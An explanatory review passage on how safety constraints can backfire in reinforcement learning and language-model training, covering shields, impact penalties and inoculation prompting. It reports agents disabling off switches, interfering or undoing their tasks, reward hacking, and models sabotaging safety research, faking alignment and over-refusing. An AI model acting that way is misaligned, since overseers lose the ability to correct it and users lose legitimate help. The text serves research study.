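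A designer can avoid both problems by giving each harm a fixed penalty instead of setting a limit. With penalties of 100 for a collision and 3 for a late delivery, the robot takes the fast route on every clear day, whatever happens in fog. If the pump agent loses one unit of output for each unit of leak damage, it gains about 4 units on average by inspecting. But a penalty doesn't guarantee that harm stays below any particular level, and somebody has to estimate the damage in advance. Where a hard ceiling is necessary, requiring the inspection directly would be safer than relying on a probability limit to encourage it.

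## Safe exploration: what a cautious learner never finds out

The pump agent had exact information about what an inspection could reveal, but an agent that is still learning often has much less, because it finds out how dangerous an action is by trying it. Research on *safe exploration* is about how agents can learn by trial and error without doing serious harm. Researchers usually keep the agent away from actions that look dangerous, and a stricter rule normally reduces accidents during training.

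Stricter safety constraints give an agent less data to learn from. When a rule blocks an action, the agent learns nothing new about it, so a mistaken belief that the action is dangerous can last forever. The opposite mistake tends to correct itself, because an agent that wrongly thinks an action is safe keeps taking it and sees the results. Researchers use the term *one-sided feedback* for learning only from the actions the agent takes.

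### One failure in five trials

Suppose an action fails 5% of the time and the untested fallback fails 12% of the time. A learner tries the action five times. If the observed failure rate exceeds a limit, the learner switches permanently to the fallback.

With a limit of 10%, one failure is enough, because one in five is 20%. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. With a limit of 25%, the learner drops the action only after two failures, which has a probability of 2.3%. Its expected long-run failure rate is

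0.226 × 12% + 0.774 × 5% = 6.6%

under the strict limit, and 5.2% under the loose one.

After five trials, an action's observed failure rate can only be a multiple of 20%, so a single failure puts the action over any limit below 20%. A limit of 10% can therefore reject an action whose true failure rate is only 5%.

The strict limit does better if the action really is dangerous. The table adds an action that fails 30% of the time.

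| Limit | Chance of dropping the 5% action | Long-run failure rate | Chance of dropping the 30% action | Long-run failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.6% | 6.6% | 83.2% | 15.0% |
| 25% | 2.3% | 5.2% | 47.2% | 21.5% |

The strict limit raises the failure rate by 1.4 percentage points when an action is safe and lowers it by 6.5 points when an action is dangerous. If a learner tries many such actions, the strict limit raises the overall failure rate when fewer than about 18% of them are dangerous.

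More trials would help far more than a better limit. After 50 trials, a learner with a limit of 12%, the fallback's failure rate, would drop the dangerous action 99.8% of the time and the safe one only 1.2%. However, 50 trials of the dangerous action would cause about nine more failures than the fallback. That may be acceptable if a failure means a lost file, but not if it means an injured patient. The learner would also have to test the fallback to find out how often it fails.

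### The hot stove effect

Psychologists and economists call this pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that the bias appears even if a learner keeps choosing an option, but less often after a bad experience.

Suppose an action works half the time. A learner tries it once, then ten more times if it worked or only once more if it didn't, and averages all the results. If the first try works, the expected average is 6/11, or about 55%. If it fails, the figure is 25%, because one more trial does little to offset the first failure. Across many learners the mean estimate is about 40%, even though every trial had a 50% chance of success. Denrell also shows that most learners who reason correctly by Bayes' rule end up underestimating the action.

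Computer scientists study the same problem as *apple tasting*, in which a learner finds out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it. Their results are more encouraging. Suppose a learner that always saw the answer would wrongly taste at most M₊ apples and wrongly discard at most M₋. *Apple Tasting* (2023) describes a method by Helmbold and colleagues that converts it into a learner with one-sided feedback. Over T apples, the new learner is expected to make at most

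M₊ + 2√(T M₋)

mistakes. If M₊ and M₋ are both 10, this comes to 642 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, or 6.4%, and about 6,300 in a million, or 0.6%. One-sided feedback makes learning much slower, but the share of mistakes still shrinks towards zero. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that this doesn't even require random choices. Any class of problems that a learner can master in the easiest standard setting with full feedback, it can also master deterministically with apple-tasting feedback.

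These methods work because they deliberately taste some apples they expect to reject. A learner that only follows its current best guess never does this. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) calls following the best guess the default approach in practice, and finds that it can create a feedback loop that reinforces past misjudgements.

The agent guarding servers could fall into this trap if nobody notices the intrusions it misses. Suppose it assigns a group of alerts an intrusion probability of 0.05 when the true figure is 0.3. With the correct threshold of 0.1, it never quarantines these servers, which causes on average 2 more units of harm per alert than quarantining them would. If the company quarantined and inspected 50 of them at random, it would find about 15 intrusions, rather than the two or three the agent's estimate implies. The test would have added 25 units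 of harm if the estimate had been right, but at the true rate it prevents about 100, and correcting the estimate prevents more on later alerts.

*Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) trains a classifier using this kind of random check, which can find errors that would otherwise never be discovered. But the apple-tasting bounds treat all mistakes as equally bad. If one mistake could kill somebody, the tests have to be done in a simulator, at a small scale, or with a person ready to intervene.

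### Learning behind a shield

Engineers can also let the agent propose any action and have a shield or a person block the dangerous ones. This prevents accidents during training, but because the agent never experiences them, it may not learn to avoid them by itself.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested human intervention on three Atari games. They labelled certain outcomes as catastrophes, such as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame and replaced any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. The agent also received a penalty for each attempt. The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over the blocking.

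The Pong agent mastered the game without causing a catastrophe, but it kept attempting catastrophic actions about once every 80 episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers ended the agent's learning and removed the randomness from its choices. They attribute the continued attempts to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses old lessons while it learns new ones. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept drifting, ranging from one in a billion to 0.3.

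Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that had a human blocker at first and then only the penalty. These agents mostly avoided catastrophes, but their catastrophe rate levelled off above zero. That is a good reason to leave the blocker on, and the researchers' scheme keeps it on permanently. The experiment doesn't show that blocking made the agents more dangerous than they would have been without it, since agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

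The blocker also has to learn from examples of danger, so a more careful agent would have made the blocker much harder to build. In Pong, the untrained agent attempted a catastrophe once in every 166 observations, so the person collected 120 examples in about four hours. An agent that already avoided catastrophes would attempt one about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would take 110 days of continuous watching.

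In Road Runner, the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. An early version of the blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered another way, in the top right corner of the screen, that the blocker's training examples didn't cover. The agent's death rate then rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Correcting errors in the blocker's training data later cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

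### Taking the shield away

More recently, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained simulated robots to reach a goal among obstacles, some with a safety filter and some without. The filter was a control barrier function, which limits how fast a robot can approach an obstacle. Some robots also received a safety reward, which penalised proposed actions that broke the filter's rule or needed correction. The table gives the share of 1,000 random test environments in which the robot reached its goal.

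| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The robot trained with only the filter did extremely well while the filter was on, but once it was removed, the robot did worse than one trained with no safety measure. Yang and colleagues give one success rate per method, so it isn't clear how much this gap would vary between training runs. The safety reward almost eliminated the problem. It also accounted for nearly all of the robot's safety without the filter, while the filter mainly prevented violations during training.

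In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analyse one way safety filters can hinder learning, which they call *action aliasing*. These filters replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, so many different proposals lead to the same result. Suppose a filter limits a robot's speed towards a wall to 0.5 metres per second. Whether the robot proposes 0.6 or 5 metres per second, it moves at 0.5 and earns the same reward, so it never learns that the second proposal is much worse. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, which here is 0.1 metres per second for the first proposal and 4.5 for the second.

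The filter also keeps the learner from encountering dangerous situations. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained three simulated robots to cross an arena with four obstacles, using a filter that prevented every collision. They then removed the filter. Robots trained with a standard method all reached their goals but collided in 98.3% of episodes. A method that learns only from the actions the robots carried out, and so avoids aliasing, reduced this to 8.0%. But in a test with 16 robots, both methods led to a collision in every episode, because the training data contained no near-collisions in crowded conditions.

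To fill this gap, Gadipudi and colleagues generated artificial near-collisions, computed what the filter would do in each and trained the policy to copy it, so no robot had to enter a dangerous situation. With this addition, neither method had any collisions in 300 episodes with three robots, and with 16 robots the collision rate fell to 7% or 13%, depending on the method. The robots became slightly less likely to reach their goals, with about 5% failing in the original arena.

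Every robot in that study trained under a filter, so the results show that the robots depended on it, but not whether training without one would have been safer. The results also suggest that a penalty may not be enough in harder tasks. When Gadipudi and colleagues applied the approach from *CBF-RL* to the same arena, the robots collided in 44% of episodes without the filter, and only 11% reached their goals.

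A shield can also increase harm it wasn't designed to prevent. In *ShieldNN* (2020), a filter kept a simulated vehicle away from obstacles, but vehicles trained with it hit the curb more often than those trained without it, in training and in later tests.

### Letting a robot back away

A safety rule may also keep an agent near danger by slowing its retreat. A robot near the edge of its permitted area should approach the edge cautiously but be free to move away. A safety layer called ATACOM slows movement in both directions. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a modified version that slows only movement towards the edge.

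Suppose the layer reduces speed at right angles to the edge by a factor of ten. In the original version, a robot arm commanded to retreat at 1 metre per second moves at only 0.1. In the new version, it retreats at full speed but still moves at only 0.1 when commanded to approach at 1 metre per second. With a perfect model of the robot and its limits, the new version keeps the original's safety guarantee, because the only actions it stops restricting were already safe.

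Magliano and colleagues compared the two versions on three simulated tasks, with 15 training runs for each method:

- An industrial KUKA arm hits an air hockey puck into a goal without exceeding its joint limits or hitting the table.
- A simpler arm with three joints does the same in two dimensions.
- A quadrotor follows a target along a figure of eight, with a large cylinder in the middle.

The robots learned faster with the new version on all three tasks. They broke their limits more than with the old version in the first stage of training, when they moved around more, but generally less or about as much afterwards. Magliano and colleagues suggest that robots which could leave risky areas quickly learned to stay out of them. But the safety gain was small. The paper reports violations only in graphs, where both versions stay close to zero, and in the KUKA task the faster movements may have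 caused a few small violations.

The restriction that the researchers removed wasn't preventing any harm, so their result doesn't show that looser constraints early in training are generally safer. When they instead let a learned constraint tolerate more violation, using five training runs for each setting, violations increased. In another variant, removing an early phase in which the robot moved without constraints made training safer. Their results support a rule that restricts the right movements, which may be stricter or looser than the old one.

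### A weak case against conservative training

Language models also learn in stages, and developers often make the first stage conservative in the hope of making later ones safer. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this can backfire. They used direct preference optimisation to train Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, on pairs of better and worse answers. The method has a setting, β, and higher values hold the model more strongly to its original behaviour, which makes the training more conservative. They used β values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379.

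They then trained each version further on school mathematics problems. The reward came from three smaller models that had learned to predict which answers people prefer. Such a *reward model* is imperfect, and a policy can earn a higher score without giving better answers, which is known as *reward hacking*. To measure this, Sahoo and colleagues tracked the gap

G(t) = proxy(t)/proxy(0) − true(t)/true(0),

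where "proxy" is the reward model's score, "true" is the share of correct answers and t is the training step. They added up the gap over time, counting it as zero whenever it was negative. This cumulative damage came to 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

The evidence for this result is poor, though it would be an important reversal if it were reliable. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation between β and damage, significant at the 5% level. Three values can come in only six orders, so chance alone would put them in increasing order 17% of the time, and no result with three points could reach the 5% level. They also recommend that future studies report the variation over at least three training runs, but give only one damage figure for each β.

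The proposed mechanism doesn't fit the measurements either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β narrows the range of answers the model gives, and that during further training the model quickly learns to exploit the reward model's errors in that range. But *entropy*, their measure of how varied the model's choices are, was between 0.81 and 0.82 for all three versions. During the later training, the most conservative version's entropy rose slightly, although they had predicted a collapse.

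Their mathematics also points the other way. In theory, direct preference optimisation gives an answer y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where π_ref is the original model and r is the reward implied by the preference data. As β grows, the exponential approaches 1 for every answer and the model returns to its original behaviour. A small β is what concentrates it on a few high-reward answers. The main text states that entropy never rises with β, but the proof in the appendix concludes that it never falls.

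The damage measure also has a problem, because it adds up only the periods when the gap was positive, and the gap was negative for most of the training. A negative gap means that accuracy had improved relative to its starting value by more than the reward model's score had. Sahoo and colleagues read this as the reward model overestimating performance, but by their own formula it means the opposite.

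For the least conservative version, the gap at times fell to about −3 million. This could happen if accuracy was zero in the first batch. The formula normally divides by this starting accuracy, but would then divide by a tiny constant instead, so a later accuracy of 36% would be enough to produce that number. A single correct answer in a later batch would then cancel any positive gap at that step, and the version's low damage score could be very weak evidence about reward hacking.

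β also set the strength of a penalty during the later training, so the three versions differed in both stages. A fair test would vary only the first stage, repeat each run several times and compare the actual accuracy of the final models. Conservative early training may still lead to more reward hacking, but this experiment doesn't establish that it does.

### When caution in training prevents damage

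The evidence that cautious training prevents accidents is much stronger, at least while the safeguard remains in place. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), a simulated quadrotor learned to fly a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt. With standard training, it broke a limit in 82.8% of training steps. Penalising violations reduced this to 67.0% at best. Combining a safety filter with safe starting positions and a penalty for needing correction reduced it to 0.22%.

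Training with the filter didn't produce a worse policy either. When the researchers tested the quadrotors with the filter on, those trained with it flew slightly better than the others, and none broke a limit. Each training step took five times as long, but the quadrotor needed fewer steps to fly well. On a real drone, where any violation might mean a crash, training with the filter would be an easy choice. The researchers acknowledge that an agent may become dependent on the filter, but they assume it will stay on.

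Other studies find similar benefits. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent crossing slippery ground beside lava learned quickly with a shield and had few accidents. An agent without one also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but kept having accidents throughout training. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a shield to agents that learn from a fixed set of records. Whatever the size of the dataset, the worst 1% of runs with a shield did better on average than the full set of runs without one. Shields are particularly useful here because the agent can't collect new data to correct a mistaken belief that an action is safe.

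In theory, a filter need not limit what an agent learns. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained behind a filter still converges to the best policy that satisfies the safety constraint, provided the filter prevents every violation and intervenes no more than necessary. An overly strict filter fails the second condition, and the agent may then never discover a better action that was safe all along. The guarantee also applies only when the policy runs with the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots to compete against each other, likewise treats using the same filter in training and deployment as critical.

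A filter that learns from experience needs data from near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, but a careful agent stops providing it. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its shield as the agent learns, and has to let the agent try actions the shield currently blocks, at some risk. *FAITH* (2026) keeps records of earlier unsafe and near-boundary events and continues to train its filter on them as the agent's behaviour changes. This makes the filter less likely to forget how to recognise danger, though old records can't cover dangers the agent has never encountered.

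## Penalties and demands for certainty that change what an agent aims at

Thresholds, shields and refusals stop an agent from doing things it would otherwise do. Other safety rules change the agent's goal. A designer might require the agent to make almost certain that it has succeeded, or penalise it for every change it makes to its surroundings. The agent then has a reason to do whatever raises its certainty or lowers its penalty, which can include harmful things it would not have done without the rule.

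### Never certain enough

An agent that has to be sure of success must keep working until it is, whereas an agent under a confidence threshold can stop or ask for help when it isn't sure enough. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make a million paperclips. After finishing the millionth, it still can't rule out a miscount or a faulty sensor, so it has a reason to count again, make spares and acquire more resources for both. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has made the same point with the enchanted broom from "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". If the broom's only goal is a full cauldron, it never stops, because each extra bucket makes it slightly more likely that the cauldron is full.

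The argument assumes that only success counts toward the agent's goal, that the probability of success never quite reaches 1, and that some further step would always raise it. It also assumes that the agent can take those steps and that nobody stops it, since a weak agent with the same goal would just waste time.

A more ordinary example shows how a demand for certainty can first help and then hurt. Suppose an agent has to preserve a company's records. Each copy has an independent 1% chance of failing and a 0.1% chance of being stolen. Losing every copy causes 1,000 units of harm, and so does each theft. The agent makes enough copies to reach the required certainty that at least one will survive.

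| Certainty required | Copies | Expected harm from loss | Expected harm from theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 99.99% | 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 99.9999% | 3 | 0.001 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 99.999999% | 4 | 0.00001 | 4 | 4.0 |

The second copy is well worth making, but each one after that adds more risk of theft than it removes risk of loss. An agent that only maximised the chance of survival would never stop copying. The problem is worse if the failures aren't independent. If there is one chance in 100,000 that the original was already corrupted, no number of copies can raise the certainty above 99.999%. An agent that needs 99.9999% would have to find another way to reach it, such as gaining access to the systems the records came from.

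One response is to limit the agent's effort by penalizing each step. If preserving the records is worth 1,000 units to the agent, the second copy adds 9.9 units and the third only about 0.1. Any penalty between those two figures makes the agent stop at two copies. That range leaves a wide margin for error, but the method works only for steps that somebody has thought to penalize. The agent might still store a third copy on another department's server if doing so appears to carry no penalty.

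Another reply is *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough. Bostrom objects that an extreme plan is also good enough, so a satisficing agent might still choose it. A stricter standard makes this more likely, because it eliminates the modest plans first. If the required certainty is 99%, a plan with a single copy qualifies, but at 99.9999% only plans with three or more copies do.

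Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes an agent that starts with a set of plans people consider reasonably safe, such as those the company's staff might make, and picks one at random from the best fraction q instead of searching for the best possible plan. No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original set, so the expected harm can't rise by more than that factor. If one staff plan in 100,000 would be disastrous, an agent that picks from the top 1% will choose a disastrous plan at most once in 1,000 times. Demanding better results means making q smaller, which weakens the guarantee. At q = 0.001%, the guarantee no longer rules out choosing a disastrous plan every time.

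All of this is theory, and the coding agents described earlier had the opposite problem. They were far too confident in work that had failed, and would benefit from somewhat stricter demands for certainty, like the agent that moves from one copy to two.

### Charging for change

Designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone. *Impact penalties* try to get around this by charging the agent for changing the world, whatever the change is. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form. At each step the agent receives

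r − β d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the current state, s′ is a *baseline* state for comparison, d measures how far apart the two are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. An agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for that, but a small gain in speed shouldn't outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that β also acts as the multiplier on an implied limit, as λ did for cost limits. Raising it therefore tightens the constraint.

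The choice of the measure d can make outcomes worse. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste, whether or not the waste is toxic. Suppose one reaction makes 100 units of product and 10 kg of oxygen, and another makes 97 units and 4 kg of poison. With no penalty, the AI chooses the first. It switches to the second once the penalty exceeds 0.5 units per kilogram, and shuts the plant down only when the penalty exceeds about 24. Between those two values, the AI releases poison that it would not have released without a penalty.

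Krakovna and colleagues measure impact by what the agent makes impossible. Let R(s; x) be how easily the agent can get from state s to state x, from 0 for impossible to 1. Their measure, *relative reachability*, is the average loss over all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. Breaking a hundred vases therefore incurs a larger penalty than breaking one. The choice of baseline matters just as much, and they tested it in *gridworlds*, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares.

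### Saving the sushi and breaking the vase

In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and knocking the sushi off the belt on the way makes the trip no faster or slower. If the penalty uses the starting state as its baseline, the agent is penalized once the person has eaten, because every state with sushi in it has become unreachable. The agent can avoid the penalty by knocking the sushi off the belt before the person eats it. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*, and it happens because the penalty applies to changes whether or not the agent caused them.

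One remedy is to compare the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. This removes the penalty for the sushi, which the person eats in that world too, but it causes *offsetting* in the Vase world, where the agent undoes what it was rewarded for. There, a vase on a belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a change, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. To avoid further penalties, the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

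The table shows results for relative reachability with discounting, which makes states count for less the longer they take to reach. A score of 1 means the agent behaved as its designers wanted, and 0 means it interfered or offset.

| Penalty and baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state | 0 | Near 1 |
| Doing nothing since the start | Near 1 | 0 |
| Doing nothing for the last step | Near 1 | Near 1 |

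In two of the six cases with a penalty, the agent did much worse than without one. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight strengths for each penalty, from 0.1 to 300, and reported the best, so a weaker or stronger penalty in that range wouldn't have helped.

However, they built these worlds to expose bad incentives. Neither contains anything for the penalty to protect, so the penalty could only do harm. In another of their worlds, taking the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it can't be retrieved. The agent with no penalty took that route and scored 0, while agents with the relative reachability penalty scored close to 1 with every baseline.

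The agent also loses no reward by interfering in the Sushi world, so even a weak penalty caused it to interfere. If saving the dish required a detour, the agent would interfere only when β times the penalty avoided was greater than the reward lost. For example, if interfering avoided a penalty of 0.2 but lost 2 points of reward, the person would miss dinner only if the penalty was strict enough that β was above 10.

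Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turn interference into a formal definition. Remove the reward for the task, so that the agent receives only the safety term. Let W(π) be the total it then expects from a policy π, and let π′ be the default policy, such as doing nothing. The safety term creates an incentive to interfere if some policy has

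W(π) > W(π′).

An agent with no task should have no reason to do anything. The paper's own method rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. The basic version fails this test because a person who eats some food makes every future task involving that food impossible, so the agent has a reason to stop them. The revised version ignores tasks that would have become impossible by default, and the paper proves that this removes the incentive in any world without chance events.

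### Comparing one step at a time

The last row of the table uses the *stepwise* baseline, which compares the current state with the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing for just the last step. The agent receives a penalty once, when it moves the vase. Putting the vase back does not cancel that penalty, so the agent has no reason to do it.

But some actions cause damage later. If the agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes a broken vase. The usual fix is to predict what would happen if the agent took its latest action and then did nothing, predict what would happen if it skipped that action too, and penalize the difference. This penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it puts the vase on the belt.

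The stepwise baseline also removes the incentive to prevent damage that the agent's earlier actions will cause. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, because the penalty is based on what would happen if it did nothing afterwards. Closing the door takes effort and doesn't reduce that penalty, so the agent leaves it open and the vase breaks. Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer to compare with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start, the baseline that caused offsetting in the Vase world.

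Lindner and colleagues try to separate the two cases. Closing the door undoes something the agent did on the way to its goal, which is good, while putting the vase back on the belt undoes what the task was meant to achieve. Designers usually reward completing the task, here getting the vase off the belt, but not the result they wanted, a vase that stays intact. The 2020 paper suggests continuing to reward the agent as long as the task remains complete. Lindner and colleagues reply that this could make the agent ignore the side effects of the completed state, doesn't suit tasks without a clear end, and gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off while it is still receiving reward. They conclude that none of the existing baselines allows only the good kind of undoing.

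### Preserving the ability to do other things

*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced together with the stepwise baseline, measures impact by how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. For an action a in state s, the penalty is

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing and Qᵢ is the most the agent could then achieve on goal i. They divide this by the total ΣQᵢ(s, ∅) and multiply it by a strength λ before subtracting it from the reward. The other goals don't have to be sensible. In a gridworld with a crate that the agent shouldn't push into a corner, five randomly generated ones were enough, because a wedged crate gets in the way of so many goals.

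The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would never discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. If somebody is about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch only increases what the agent can achieve compared with being off. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in 2018, using the baseline of doing nothing since the start. Agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, and agents penalised for changes in either direction didn't. However, penalising gains also discourages an agent from making things better.

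A penalty that covers only one step can fail to deter an agent from disabling its off switch. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. With the discount factor of 0.996 used in their experiments, staying on forever is worth 250 units. If the agent does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, which leaves 249 units. Disabling the switch immediately therefore incurs a penalty of only 1, although the agent would have lost all 250 if it had left the switch alone. A version of their agent with no model of the future failed the test for this reason. Comparing predictions over several steps captures the full difference.

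None of this helps when doing nothing is dangerous. If an AI is driving on a highway and stops controlling the car, it will probably crash. Lindner and colleagues say this is particularly bad for the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with letting go of the controls at that step. Comparing with inaction since the start can be just as bad if the AI took over while the car was already moving. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that, on a winding road, the agent wouldn't be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway.

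With attainable utility preservation, the agent might even let the car crash. Suppose that at each bend, the car could achieve a total of 10 on its other goals if it steers and 2 if it doesn't and crashes. The penalty for steering is then (10 − 2)/2, or 4, times λ. If the car gets 1 unit of reward for each step it stays on the road, steering is worthwhile only when λ is below 0.25. Under a stricter penalty, the agent lets the car crash, because a wrecked car gets no reward but also incurs no penalty. The default value of λ in the gridworld experiments was 0.67.

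The remedy is a baseline that is actually safe, such as continuing to follow the road, but someone has to design it for each kind of task. The strength of the penalty, λ, also has to be chosen carefully. In the gridworlds, any λ above 1 made the agent stay away from its goal, because the penalty for ending the episode was larger than the reward. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a strict penalty and loosening it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be so narrow that the designer goes straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent runs, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

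Penalising a specific harm is safer than penalising change in general. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do each other favours, including "trap" favours that can harm an absent team. Penalising those harms reduced the share of trap favours that did damage from 43.9% to 24.1%. Agents also became somewhat less helpful, granting 70.5% of all favours compared with 77.5% without the penalty, but the results show no sign of a reversal.

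### Permission to cheat

Training can also change a language model's aims in ways that its reward doesn't specify. Developers often train models on programming tasks that count as solved when automatic tests pass. A model can sometimes pass the tests without solving the problem, for instance by ending the program before any test runs. Forbidding this form of reward hacking seems like an obvious precaution.

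For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model knowledge of several such hacks, either through invented documents or in its prompt, and then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where the hacks worked. The model learned to hack, and it also began cooperating with malicious users, sabotaging safety research and pretending to share its developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from one narrow fault to many others *emergent misalignment*.

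They then repeated the training with a line in the prompt describing hacking as acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The model still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but its wider misalignment was 75% to 90% lower. The usual explanation is that training rewards the hack regardless of the prompt. If the model associates hacking with bad behaviour, each reward also strengthens that association, but when the prompt permits hacking, it is just a way of following instructions.

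Two groups have tried to reproduce the result with models that anyone can download, and their results disagree. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were incorrect, so that only a hack could pass them. They then tested for misbehaviour such as framing a colleague or blackmailing someone to prevent monitoring. Five training runs without permission to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on their combined scale, where higher is worse. Models trained with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

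At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) got much weaker results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models learned to hack reliably, but wider misalignment was inconsistent. In the four worst runs where the prompt described the hacks, misalignment averaged only 4.0% to 6.4% across six tests. They also trained a small model, Olmo-7B, with six versions of the prompt, and it learned to hack under all of them, including one that told it not to hack and one that asked it to. On the two tests that showed the most misalignment, the highest rates came with inoculation prompts, the opposite of Anthropic's finding. These results don't support the method, but they are weak evidence against it because there was only one run per prompt and little misalignment to reduce.

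The effect of permission also seems to depend on how the model receives it. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents describing hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model came to speak well of hacking, even when challenged. After it learned to hack, however, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every run that had neither the documents nor permission in the prompt. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link between hacking and misbehaviour instead of breaking it.

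Inoculation may also hide some of the misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on data that made it claim to be Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used a particular format. Adding the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training nearly eliminated this in most runs. But when the same prompt appeared in later tests, almost every answer claimed to be Hitler. Some models even claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt an unexpected character, so an instruction meant as a safeguard triggered the behaviour it prohibited. These models learned from fixed examples, unlike Anthropic's, which learned from their own attempts. In a different experiment, on a model trained to give false answers, the original prompt brought back less misalignment when the model learned from its own answers (11.6%, compared with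 21.6%). Anthropic has also found that longer training sometimes weakens inoculation.

These studies don't show that developers should stop trying to prevent hacking. Jose and Stastny also trained models on a version of the tasks with the loopholes closed, and those models neither hacked nor became more misaligned. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared inoculation with penalties for detected hacks in a small model, and its best methods performed about as well as training without loopholes. The risk arises when instructions prohibit a hack that training still rewards, because a stricter instruction may then only change what the model learns from breaking it.

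### Do safeguards against misuse cause misbehaviour?

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests even under long and skilful pressure. In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, Simeon Campos, posting as simeon_c (November 2026), suspects that this training makes models "paranoid" about anything close to a forbidden subject, so that they act against their own users and seek power in those areas. Companies would then have to choose between preventing misuse and preventing misalignment.

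The idea came from one incident, in which an AI system gave Campos's cofounder, known as Davidad, something like the refusal in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Campos attributes this directly to the safeguards, but the post doesn't compare the system with a less restricted one. Over-refusal of the kind that blocked cyber defenders could explain a refusal without paranoia, but it wouldn't explain an attempt to gain power.

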